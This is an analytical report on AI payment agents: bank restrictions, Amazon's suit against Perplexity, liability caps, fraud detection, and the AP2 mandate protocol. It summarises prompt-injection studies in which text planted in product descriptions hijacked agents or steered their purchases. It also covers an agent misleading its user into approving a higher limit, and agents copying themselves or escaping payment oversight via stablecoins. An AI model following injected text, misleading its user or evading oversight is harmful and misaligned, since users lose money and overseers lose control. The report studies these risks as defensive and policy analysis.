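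But the risk of losing deposits doesn't explain everything. JPMorgan also blocks purchases by agents that use a customer's ordinary card number, though buying a $380 flight doesn't move the customer's savings to a rival. Mastercard planned to include Citi's cardholders among the first users of Agent Pay. Banks seem more willing to accept agents when the bank earns a fee, the agent has limited credentials, and a network has rules for fraud. When an agent logs in with a password, none of these conditions is met, and deposits are also at risk. All three explanations therefore probably matter, but we can't tell from the banks' conduct so far which matters most.

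Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and that officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. Regulators have another reason to accept the restrictions, which is that a sudden loss of cheap deposits could make it harder for banks to fund loans. Regulators who favor a restriction for that reason may not ask whether it is also the best way to protect customers.

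### Why did Amazon take Perplexity to court?

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in federal court in California over Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon alleges violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar state law.

Amazon argued that Perplexity disguised its Comet agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and let it keep shopping after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. It said the agent put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse for them. In Amazon's view, a company that buys things for other people should identify itself and accept a shop's decision not to deal with it.

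Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same permissions as the user it acts for, who is entitled to shop on Amazon, and that Comet keeps the user's login details on her own device. It also accused Amazon of bullying a competitor to protect its advertising, since an agent can ignore the sponsored products that a person would see. Amazon took in about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, so it has a commercial reason to exclude agents, much as banks do. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, which can buy from other companies' sites.

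In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's Comet agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused the order later that month after Perplexity appealed.

The case is about access, so it can't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. But Chesney's distinction between the user's permission and the site owner's would also help a bank sue an agent provider for logging in with a customer's password. The distinction strengthens the position of any firm that wants agents to identify themselves, which would make them easier to monitor. It also lets a firm exclude a well-behaved agent because the agent threatens its advertising or deposits.

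### How much do agent providers agree to pay?

Agent providers also use contracts to limit what they owe. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI capped its total liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set the same cap but counted only the previous six months of payments.

Suppose a customer has paid $20 a month for a year when her agent buys the $900 seat. Even if she proved that the provider was at fault, she could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's cap and $120 under Anthropic's. Someone using a free agent could recover up to $100. Because each cap covers the provider's total liability, the customer might recover nothing for a second expensive mistake.

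Courts don't always enforce such caps, and state consumer law may override them. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act might also override a cap if the agent provider works enough like a payment app to owe refunds under the Act, because the Act's ban on waivers covers a consumer's agreement with anyone, not just her bank. In most other cases, the consumer would have to challenge the cap under state law.

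These caps work against the approach of a New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS, who would make AI providers pay when their software exceeds its instructions. A provider that could enforce the $400 limit has too little reason to build a reliable check if its liability is capped at $100 or $240. The attorney's approach is harder to defend when the instruction is vague, because the provider would then owe money whenever a customer decided she had meant something else.

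If the bank's terms and the provider's cap both hold, the customer in Case A bears most of the loss, even though she is the party least able to prevent it because she can't inspect the agent's software. Colliander quotes Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, who says consumers approve goals rather than every click an agent makes.

### Is monitoring the expensive choice?

The earlier monitoring example can show why banks prefer blocking and disclaimers. The bank earns $100,000 a year from agent payments, and users gain $1 million. Bad payments cost $400,000 without monitoring, while thorough monitoring and the remaining losses together cost $230,000.

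| What the bank does | Result for the bank | Result for users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts agents, leaves losses with users and doesn't monitor | +$100,000 | +$600,000 | +$700,000 |
| Blocks agents | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accepts agents, bears the losses and monitors thoroughly | −$130,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$870,000 |

Monitoring produces the largest total gain but is the worst choice for the bank. The bank does best by disclaiming the losses, provided that courts enforce its terms. If there is more than a one in four chance that courts will make it bear every loss, its expected losses exceed the $100,000 it earns, and blocking agents becomes the better choice. A bank that is unsure of the law may therefore write the disclaimer and still block agents until it knows whether the disclaimer is enforceable.

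JPMorgan and Citi have done roughly that. Wells Fargo is closer to the first row of the table, since its terms allow for outside agents but hold the customer responsible for their mistakes. Wells Fargo says it doesn't monitor agents, probably to avoid a legal duty, but that doesn't mean it has turned off its ordinary fraud checks. It also reserves the right to make customers register their agents, which would help it monitor them if it had a reason to.

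Banks lose little business by blocking agents while few customers use them. Sucharita Kodali, a Forrester analyst quoted by Colliander, says most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them. That could change, since PYMNTS found that 37% of the heaviest AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing money. Once a bank risks losing many of those customers, it will have more to lose from refusing their agents than a few dozen logins a week. American Express has instead promised to cover some of agents' mistakes with credit cards, where agents bring in fees.

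## Can a bank or platform tell that an agent is misbehaving?

A bank that bears the loss from a bad payment has a reason to stop it, but must first recognize that the payment is bad. In the earlier monitoring example, the bank could stop 80% of bad payments without stopping any good ones. Real checks miss some bad payments and block some good ones, partly because each firm in the payment chain sees only part of what an agent does.

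### What does each firm see?

| Firm | What it usually sees | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The amount, merchant, time, some device data and the customer's past spending | The basket and the user's instruction |
| Card network | Payments to the same merchant from many banks' customers | The basket and the instruction |
| Merchant | The basket, delivery details and traces left by the visitor's browser | The instruction and the customer's spending elsewhere |
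| Acquirer | The merchant's sales, refunds and chargebacks | What the shoppers wanted |
| Agent provider | The instruction, the pages the agent read, its written reasoning and the basket | The customer's other payments and other shoppers' disputes with the seller |

In Case A, only the agent provider can see that the $900 seat breaks the user's $400 limit. In Case D, the provider sees a purchase that matches the instruction, while the acquirer or network may see dozens of customers complaining about the same shop.

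*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) divides fraud against agents into 20 classes and records which observers could notice each one. In six of the classes, the seller is who it claims to be, so checking its identity won't reveal the fraud. The seller may have the right web address, use the right payment details and deliver the service, but charge more than it should.

Seeing the agent's reasoning doesn't guarantee detection either. Srivastava and Paul ran a widely used security scanner on four classes of fraud that an observer could find in an agent's reasoning. It caught none of them, although it did catch a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, which they had included as a control. (Both work at Gordon AI and have released a detector of their own.)

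### Why do ordinary fraud models struggle with agents?

A bank trains its fraud model on past payments known to be genuine or fraudulent. The model scores each new payment by how closely it resembles the fraudulent ones. Nearly all of those past payments came from people.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) lists the signals that mattered most in one such model. The most important was the purchase amount. Others included whether the purchase happened at night, how long it had been since the last one, and how far it departed from the customer's usual spending.

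An agent can trigger all of these signals while doing its job. It might watch fares until 3 a.m., buy from a shop its user has never visited and place five orders in a minute. A hijacked agent that spends $380 in the afternoon with valid credentials, however, may look ordinary. A software update can also change overnight how thousands of customers' agents shop, so what a bank has learned about agents may go out of date.

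Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, built a detector for agents. There is little public data on agents' payments, so Ogunsusi tested the detector on 1.3 million synthetic card transactions, with 1,422 simulated agents and 12,317 attacks added. Each agent had a spending limit and a list of permitted activities.

The detector caught every payment outside an agent's permitted activities, an easy task because the system already had a list of those activities to compare payments with. It caught only 72% of attacks in which someone had manipulated or taken over a legitimate agent, as in Case B. The full system automatically approved 35% of the ordinary fraudulent payments in the data and held or rejected 1.03% of genuine ones.

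Information about customers' past behavior improved the detector far more than information about their agents did. But the purchase data were simulated to resemble those of ordinary cardholders, and the agents were added afterward. A customer's history may be much less useful for detection once an agent does her shopping.

### How many of the warnings would be right?

Bad payments are rare, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. The bank in the earlier example handles 1,000,000 agent payments a year, of which 1,000 are bad and cost $400 each. Suppose its detector catches 80% of the bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

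- It catches 800 of the 1,000 bad payments.
- It wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good payments.
- Of its 10,790 flags, only about 7% are right.

If the bank caught every bad payment, the share of flagged payments that are actually bad would rise to just 9%. Flagging 0.1% of good payments instead of 1% would raise that share to 44%. A bank in this position should therefore reduce false alarms before trying to catch the last few frauds.

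Ogunsusi's detector wrongly flagged about the same share of genuine payments as in this example, but caught only 65% of the fraud. Even so, its published rates imply that about 27% of its flags were correct, because fraud was nearly six times as common in its test data as it is here.

The detector is worth having only if each false flag costs less than about $17. Without monitoring, the bad payments cost $400,000. The detector costs $150,000 to run and fails to prevent $80,000 of losses, for a total of $230,000. The $170,000 difference has to cover the cost of 9,990 false flags.

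A text message asking the user to confirm the payment costs a few cents, well below that limit. But if the bank instead declines the payment and a shop loses a sale that would have earned it $40, the false flags cost more than the detector saves. When about 13 out of 14 warnings are wrong, users may also start approving payments without reading the messages.

The loss rule changes this calculation. If the bank bears only half the losses, the detector saves it $160,000 and costs $150,000, which leaves only about $1 to spend on each false flag. The bank may also ignore the costs to shops and users, and decline payments that a cheap message would have cleared.

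### How could a bank learn what the user allowed?

A bank that knows the user's $400 limit doesn't have to guess about Case A, because $900 exceeds it. Getting that limit to the bank in a form it can trust takes several technologies.

One way to check an agent is to verify its identity. The agent's provider registers with a card network or another trusted body, and the agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key. A shop or network can then check the signature against the register. Davidovic and Tourpe describe how Visa and Mastercard combine registration, signatures and tokens to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. A bank that knows which company supplied an agent can also compare complaints about different providers. But a valid identity doesn't show that the agent is following its instructions. The system also doesn't cover agents that fill in ordinary web pages, which placed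 80% of agent orders in Forter's Black Friday count.

Limited payment tokens reduce what an agent can do with the user's money. PYMNTS warns that an agent sent to buy one item may be able to access more of the user's bank account than it needs. A token can instead be set to work only for one seller, for example, up to $400, until Friday. The network can decline any payment outside those limits without knowing why the agent tried it.

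A signed mandate can carry more detail. The best-documented system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes it, the purchase of the $380 seat could work like this:

1. The agent turns the user's request into precise conditions, such as one ticket from either of two named airlines for up to $400.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows her the conditions. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the system creates a signed "open" mandate that only this agent can use.
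3. The agent finds a seat, and the airline signs the details of the order.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact order and sends it with the open one.
5. The airline checks the conditions on the seller and the items. The wallet or other firm that supplies the card credential checks the conditions on the payment, as does the card network if one is involved.
6. The airline and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

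If a check fails or a firm doesn't understand a condition, the payment doesn't go ahead on the agent's authority alone. In the second case, the firm can ask the user to approve the order herself. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists ready-made conditions for amounts, total budgets, repeat purchases, payees and items, and developers can add others.

The issuer may also receive the payment mandate, but AP2 assigns the required checks to other firms. An issuer that bears the loss may therefore depend on a wallet provider to enforce the limit.

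### Which of the four cases would a mandate expose?

| Case | What a check against the mandate would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent exceeds its limit | The $900 charge, if the mandate includes the $400 ceiling | A ticket for the wrong day, if nobody made "Friday" a condition |
| B: planted text hijacks the agent | A payment to anyone outside the list of allowed payees, or above the ceiling | A manipulated choice between products the mandate permits |
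| C: a thief steals credentials | A purchase by a thief who lacks the agent's signing key | Purchases within the limits by a thief who has the key, or with a card number at a shop that doesn't ask for a mandate |
| D: a fake shop deceives the agent | A payment to a shop outside the list of allowed sellers | The fake shop, if the user let the agent choose the seller |

A mandate helps most when the user's wishes fit into a number or a list. In Case D, the fake shop can sign its $360 order just as a real airline would. A mandate that listed only two airlines would protect the user but stop the agent from finding a better fare elsewhere. Strict limits can also block purchases the user would welcome, such as a £202 product when the agent's limit is £200.

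### What happened when researchers attacked the protocol?

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) quotes the statement in AP2's security document that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". The protocol aims instead to limit what a manipulated agent can do. Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested the protocol with Google's sample software and small Gemini models, placing hostile text in sellers' product descriptions.

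In 50 trials of one attack, the agent looked up another user's payment details 90% of the time. In 50 trials of another, it produced an altered cart 56% of the time. A subtler attack used only a false claim, such as that the cheaper product was no longer available, rather than instructions. In 90 trials of that attack, the agent chose the more expensive product 73% of the time.

Louck and colleagues improved the wording of the instruction-based attacks over several rounds. The success rates in the first round were only 32% and 14%, so the final figures reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve.

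How often the false claims worked depended heavily on the model. They worked in 23% to 73% of trials across 17 Google models, in 41% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in 1% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse. More capable models weren't reliably safer, so a bank can't use an agent's general ability to judge how well it resists false claims.

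Google's assistant, a finished consumer product, was also vulnerable to false claims on web pages. It followed them in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording, and never recommended the more expensive product when the page contained no such claim. When the researchers pasted a false claim into the chat instead, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials.

Louck and colleagues then applied AP2's limits to manipulated purchases. A list of allowed payees blocked all 634 payments that an attacker had redirected, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling accepted all 597 unrequested extras, because the total price hadn't changed. Louck and colleagues also designed checks that compare the cart with what the seller displayed, and these can catch the extras. But none of the checks rejected any of 68 purchases in which a false claim had steered the agent to a more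 expensive product, because the agent had bought a real item at its listed price.

Some of AP2's protection also depends on developers using it. Google's sample agent for purchases that the user approves in person contained no limits, though its sample for purchases made in the user's absence included a payee list and a price range.

One remedy for steered purchases is to ask the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets her request. This rule flagged all 68 steered purchases, but it also flagged 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of premium products. In all 16, the user hadn't stated a budget. The rule didn't flag the other eight because it counts a stated budget as permission to spend. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't flag a purchase if a seller steered the agent to a more expensive product within the budget.

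Manipulation can also begin before the user signs. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a user who wants a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest seller leads the agent to request permission to spend $80, and the agent presents the higher limit as room for extra costs at checkout. The user approves, and the seller charges $80. Her signature is valid, and in a dispute it would be evidence that she agreed to the higher price.

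Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so their demonstrations show what is possible but not how often it happens. Earlier tests in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found that AP2 protects the transaction but doesn't control how the agent decides, though they covered only ten trials of a single shopping task.

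### Do agents behave like people in simulated markets?

Experiments with simulated markets suggest that a bank should be careful about judging agents by what it knows about people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with the human subjects of a 2011 experiment. In these markets, as in car repair, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

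When the human buyers couldn't check what they had received or see a seller's past conduct, sellers overcharged 79% of the time and provided too little service 73% of the time. When buyers could verify the service, sellers couldn't overcharge, but they still provided too little 53% of the time. Similarly, a signed mandate can prove what the agent bought, but not that the purchase was a good one.

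When buyers could verify the service, AI sellers' average profit per period fell from 2.04 to 0.69 units in the version where the researchers gave the agents no particular objective. Human sellers' profit fell less, from 2.36 to 1.96. A safeguard's effect on people may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on agents.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation of a market run by agents, found that some models were easier to manipulate than others. Models also differed more in performance as the market became more complex. A bank could use this information if agent registration included the underlying model, but it would need new tests whenever the provider changed that model.

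### How much information would firms have to share?

Suppose a fake airline site takes money from 100 users who have cards from 50 banks. Each bank sees an average of two payments, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The card network sees all 100, and the agent provider may have a copy of the page that deceived its agents. Together, the network and the provider could identify the site much sooner than any one bank could.

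AP2 argues that without a shared protocol, firms would be unable "to collect common signals across all agent transactions". But the protocol does little to organize how firms exchange fraud data. It has an optional field for risk signals collected when the user approves the mandate. Aviv and colleagues rate tampering with this field as one of the eight high risks, because the signature does not protect it. The UK's experience with scam refunds suggests that sharing data in real time helps little until most firms take part.

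Resolving disputes also requires shared records. The user's agent and the merchant hold the record of what the agent bought, while the payment firms hold the record of what it was allowed to pay. AP2 doesn't specify how a bank should obtain the merchant's record, and whoever stands to lose the dispute may be slow to provide it. Privacy rules could also require firms to delete the evidence.

Sending the bank the whole conversation would solve some of these problems but greatly reduce the user's privacy. A user might tell her agent that she is flying to Denver for medical treatment, which the bank doesn't need to know to enforce a $400 limit. AP2 therefore sends the conditions on items to the merchant and the conditions on payment to the payment firms, and the agent reveals only what each check requires. This can also keep a seller from learning the user's limit and raising its price to match.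 But it also means the payment firms can't tell whether the basket makes sense.

In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent could prove that a price is below the user's limit without revealing either figure. The proposal includes no measured results, and such a proof would not show whether the agent had chosen well.

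Common standards are also unfinished. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, announced in April that it would develop rules for agents based partly on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which records what a user authorized. Published detection rates so far come from synthetic payments or test software, and no bank appears to have released results for its own customers' agents.

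Even once a standard is finished, a bank may not want to receive the user's limit. Knowing the limit can make the bank liable for a company's loss, and it saves the bank little when a consumer's agent overspends.

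## Could payment firms serve as an oversight layer for AI agents?

In Cases A to D, the user regrets the payment. An AI agent could also do harm with payments that nobody disputes, for example by renting servers to send phishing emails. Some researchers want payment firms to help stop this kind of harm too, because an agent without money can't do much. Payment firms have policed other people's conduct before, with mixed results.

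### Why use finance to control agents?

Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* gives the fullest version of the argument. He works in the Bank of England's payments operations division and wrote the article in 2025 for the bank's staff blog, which publishes employees' own views.

Denton writes that an agent with money can buy computing power to copy itself, advertise on social media, or hire people for tasks it can't do alone. He notes that in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired someone through the odd-job site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

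Some governments have tried to control AI through the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Denton names four properties that make computing power a useful control point, and finds the same four in finance:

- It is quantifiable. Payments come in exact amounts, so a regulator can cap them.
- It is concentrated. Most payments pass through a small number of card networks, large banks and processors.
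- It is detectable. Those firms can see the payments.
- It is excludable. They can refuse a payment or close an account.

Denton suggests five measures for regulators to consider. They could require people to register the wallets their agents control, tighten the software connections through which agents reach financial services, and cap what agents spend or restrict what they buy. Payment firms could flag unusual payments for review, and regulators could prepare emergency powers to cut agents off. People would keep their current financial freedom. Denton thinks losing access to payments could work as a kill switch, and that the controls needn't be perfect as long as they make forbidden payments difficult. Regulators can relax the controls if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared.

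Denton draws on a broader proposal by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare agents to drivers. Lessons make a driver safer, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. Chan and colleagues want similar infrastructure around agents:

- Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company, much as a license plate links a car to its owner.
- An agent channel would carry agents' traffic separately, so a service could shut it down in an emergency without stopping its human customers.
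- An oversight layer would flag suspicious actions and let someone step in.
- A rollback would undo an action.

Card networks already have rough versions of all four in their agent registration, tokens, fraud checks and chargebacks. This is an advantage because Chan and colleagues see adoption as a problem for every kind of agent infrastructure. Banks also have long experience of "know your customer" checks. In September, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, warned that "know your agent" would be the next compliance challenge (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*).

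Denton's argument is weakest on detection. A bank can see every payment its customers make, but it often can't tell when an agent made one through an ordinary web page. A cap on agents' spending therefore has no effect when the agent passes for its user.

### Did cutting off payments stop spam sellers?

Some of the best evidence on payments as a control point comes from a study of spam. Around 2011, a team of computer scientists bought pills, software, herbal products and fake watches from shops that advertised by spam. They worked with the bank that issued their cards to identify the acquirers, the banks that took the payments for the shops. Their 76 purchases went through just 13 acquirers, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

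Spammers could easily replace most of what they needed. A new web address cost less than $1, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Payment processing was much harder to replace. The team found no processor that would open an account for such a business in less than five days, and processors often held back part of the seller's money.

Some of the same researchers tested the idea in a follow-up published in 2012. They completed 429 orders from 40 sales operations over about two years. During that time, the owners of several brands began making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks, whose contracts forbid acquirers from serving sellers of counterfeits. Nearly all the accounts the brand owners complained about disappeared within 30 days.

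The researchers recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from a seller after one of its accounts had gone quiet.

| Next purchase from the same seller | After an account with no complaint (185 accounts) | After an account with a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

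The complaints seem to have led sellers to switch banks much more often than to go out of business. Switching was still expensive, because a seller lost orders while it looked for a new bank and could forfeit more than $1 million held by the old one.

Complaints worked best against counterfeit software, where one large software company pursued every seller it could find and each new account they opened. For 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew a complaint, the researchers could never buy from the seller again. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software operations had closed, but at least two had survived by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. Some purchases may also have failed only because the seller recognized the researchers.

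The pharmacies found ways to avoid detection. Card payments carry a code for the type of business, and at first close to 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right one. By the end of the study, about 70% had a wrong code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, although this also drove away customers. In a 2016 talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described how rogue processors had since built systems to block test purchases while letting real orders through, and how they shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

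Agents would be harder to control than the spam sellers in one respect. The sellers had to receive card payments, which requires a merchant account and days of checks, whereas an agent mainly needs to send money. People at the Clifford Chance roundtable noted that software can create millions of crypto wallets in seconds.

Overseeing agents would be easier in another respect, because a card network could reach most agent orders through the three companies behind Muse, Grok and ChatGPT. But someone who wants to misuse an agent can run one on their own computer. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor such an agent, though the businesses it deals with could report it.

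### What happens when banks fear a fine for missing something?

Denton's other precedent is the law against money laundering, which requires banks to watch for suspicious payments and report them. Banks risk reporting too much. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that pays a fine for failing to report a payment that later turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. The authorities use the reports to decide what to investigate.

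Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, 100 of which launder money. Its software flags 90 of the laundering payments and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the flagged payments, one report in 12 is correct.

The other 10 cases are among the 8,920 payments that the software didn't flag. Suppose the authorities will discover one of those 10. Each unflagged payment that the bank leaves unreported then has a 1 in 8,920 chance of leading to a fine. If each report costs the bank $20, then once the fine exceeds about $178,000, reporting an unflagged payment costs less than the expected fine for leaving it out, so the bank reports all 10,000 payments. Only one report in 100 is then correct, which is no better than picking payments at random.

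The fine can also be too low to make the bank monitor at all, which happens below about $3,500 if monitoring costs $1 per payment. Takáts also concludes, surprisingly, that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the authorities will investigate those crimes more, which already raises the bank's risk of a fine.

US figures fit the model. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. The US agency that collects the reports also complained that banks were filing them whether or not the payment was suspicious. This evidence is suggestive at best, because prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

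Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action. The increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure on banks helps until it becomes too strong.

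The design of the rules matters too. Both the United States and Europe have moved from fixed reporting rules toward letting banks judge risks for themselves, partly to reduce useless reports, according to *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022). The number of reports rose anyway in most countries, but in the Netherlands it fell and the reports became more useful, perhaps because Dutch banks and regulators cooperate more closely.

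A law that fined banks heavily for every harmful agent they missed would probably lead them to file too many reports, because fraud models are already unreliable at telling good agents from bad ones. Takáts suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would discourage useless reports, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole to avoid making banking more expensive overall.

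A bank can also avoid fines by dropping the customer, which his model leaves out. Payment firms have done something similar to online pharmacies. The digital-rights group EFF says processors' restrictions on drug sales have left card customers mostly with unregulated pharmacies that lie about what they sell. That fits the spam researchers' finding that more pharmacies used false codes as the networks paid closer attention. Neither source counts the honest pharmacies that lost their accounts, so we can't tell how large this harm was. A broad ban on agents could likewise shut out those that identify themselves and leave those that pretend to be people.

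### What would losses catch, and what would take a legal duty?

A bank that has to refund bad payments will look for anything its customers are likely to dispute. Nobody has to tell it what to look for, so it can respond to a new kind of fraud before a regulator has heard of it. But refunds give the bank no reason to look for harm that doesn't lead to a claim.

A legal duty can cover that harm, but someone has to specify what banks should look for and choose a penalty that doesn't lead them to report everything. A duty also applies only to firms that a regulator supervises. People at the Clifford Chance roundtable worried that the burden would fall on banks while the companies that build agents and payment protocols remained unregulated.

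| Harm | Would a firm that bears payment losses look for it? | Could a legal duty catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent overspends or pays a fraudster | Yes, if the firm would have to refund the payment | Yes, if the regulator knows which checks work |
| An agent rents servers to copy itself | No | Sometimes, through registration and spending caps |
| An agent buys fake reviews that damage a rival hotel | No | Probably only after someone reports it |
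| An agent leaks files without paying for anything | No | Not by watching payments |
| An agent buys services with stablecoins it has earned | No | Mainly when someone exchanges them for ordinary money |

Card networks' rules fall in between. The acquirers in the spam studies closed accounts because their contracts with Visa required it, even though few buyers seem to have asked for refunds. A network can write such a rule faster than a legislature can pass a law, but it is accountable to its owners and customers rather than to voters.

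### What if nobody can ask for a refund?

An agent might earn money by doing odd jobs online and spend $200 a month on servers to run copies of itself. The server company gets paid on time and the cardholder doesn't complain. The bank's loss on these payments is therefore zero in the formula from the monitoring example, so the bank has no financial reason to examine them, no matter what share of losses the law makes it bear.

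A spending cap might limit how many copies the agent could run. But thousands of small businesses also spend $200 a month on servers, and the bank can't see what the servers do. The server company is much better placed to notice. Payment records that linked the agent to a person would still help afterward, because investigators would know whom to ask. Denton suggests starting with ways to gather evidence on how agents use the financial system, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about it.

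The rival hotel in the table knows it has suffered a loss, but it can't dispute the charge for the fake reviews because it took no part in the payment. The software companies in the spam studies were in the same position, and many of their losses came from sales in which the buyer got the cheap software he wanted. The companies still succeeded because the card networks accepted complaints from outsiders and could punish an acquirer that ignored them.

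Card networks have also acted for outsiders without such a rule. In 2013, Visa, Mastercard and American Express said they would stop processing payments for websites that publish police mug shots and charge to remove them. Boise State Public Radio's *Credit Cards Under Pressure To Police Online Expression* (2013) treats this as part of a wider campaign for card companies to police websites. People who paid to have their photos removed got what they paid for, so refunds would have given the networks little reason to act.

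Something similar could work for agents if people had somewhere to complain. Chan and colleagues propose a system through which both people and agents could report incidents. They warn that it might attract many false reports, some from attackers trying to distract investigators. Agents would also create harder cases than counterfeits did. A software company knows which sellers it has licensed, but no one has a similar list of fake reviews.

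An agent can do many harmful things without making a payment. It could leak its user's files, or send other agents a message with hidden instructions that make them pass the message on. Muse is free to its users, so payment firms may not even have a subscription payment to stop.

Denton answers that an agent can't do much at scale without money. This is convincing for hiring people or buying advertisements, but less so for crimes that use computers. At the time of the spam research, criminals could rent hacked machines for as little as half a cent each. An agent that rented a thousand would spend $5, far too little for a spending cap to stop, and it could pay the seller outside the card networks. At best, then, a payment firm could punish this conduct after someone else had discovered it, by cutting off the agent's other purchases.

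### Can an agent avoid the banks by paying in stablecoins?

Developers have legitimate reasons to avoid cards. Card networks authorize each purchase separately, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, consider a poor fit for agents that make frequent small payments, such as those for data. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, explains that an agent also can't simply become a party to a deal in traditional finance, because banks must first identify their customers and screen them for money laundering. An agent with a wallet can trade immediately, without these checks, in decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain do some of the work of banks and exchanges.

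Denton replies that most of what an agent might want to buy still depends on the regulated financial system. Someone who wants to hire workers with crypto usually has to convert it to ordinary money eventually, and regulators can watch the exchanges where this happens. He also expects decentralized networks to concentrate around a few exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which would create new places to apply controls.

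Current blockchain payment systems offer some support for the idea that payment firms could oversee AI agents. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which the agent only signs an approval and a company known as a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain. A facilitator could refuse to serve an unregistered agent. But an agent can also submit payments itself, so it may not need a facilitator.

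Some crypto wallets can enforce their own limits, such as a daily spending cap. These protect owners from their agents' mistakes, but they don't protect other people from an owner who wants to cause harm, because the owner sets the limits.

Monitoring exchanges leaves a similar gap. An exchange may see a customer turn $1,000 into stablecoins, but it doesn't necessarily see what the agent buys with them. If an agent earns stablecoins from one program and spends them on another, the money never reaches an exchange.

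Denton's reply is strong for now, because agents still spend very little this way. It will weaken if more server companies and freelancers accept stablecoins and spend them without conversion. Strict controls on card payments might speed this up by giving agents' owners another reason to leave the card networks. National borders add to the difficulty, because a blockchain works the same way everywhere but each regulator has power only in its own jurisdiction.

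### What if every firm uses the same detector?

A card payment passes through an issuer, a network and an acquirer, and each can check whether it is bad. The value of having three checks depends on whether the firms make the same mistakes. Suppose each firm's detector misses 20% of bad payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of bad payments get past all three. If all three firms use the same detector on the same data, 20% get past, because the second and third checks catch nothing more.

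Firms may well end up using similar tools, such as the agent-risk products from Visa and Mastercard that Adams describes. An attacker who learned to fool a widely used detector could then fool it at every bank that used it.

Agents can also share a flaw. People at the Clifford Chance roundtable pointed out that a phishing email deceives one person at a time, while a single piece of planted text could exploit the same flaw in thousands of agents at once. A bank's detector might then miss thousands of bad payments within minutes, all for the same reason. An agent channel would let the bank pause all of those payments at once.

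Firms could share data about fraud, which can help expose a fake shop sooner, while using different models to analyze it. They also see different parts of a purchase, so an agent provider that checks the user's instructions and an acquirer that checks the seller are unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

Shared tools also spread false alarms. If one bank wrongly blocks an agent, its owner can use a card from another bank, but not if all the banks use the same blacklist.

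### Who decides which agents may pay?

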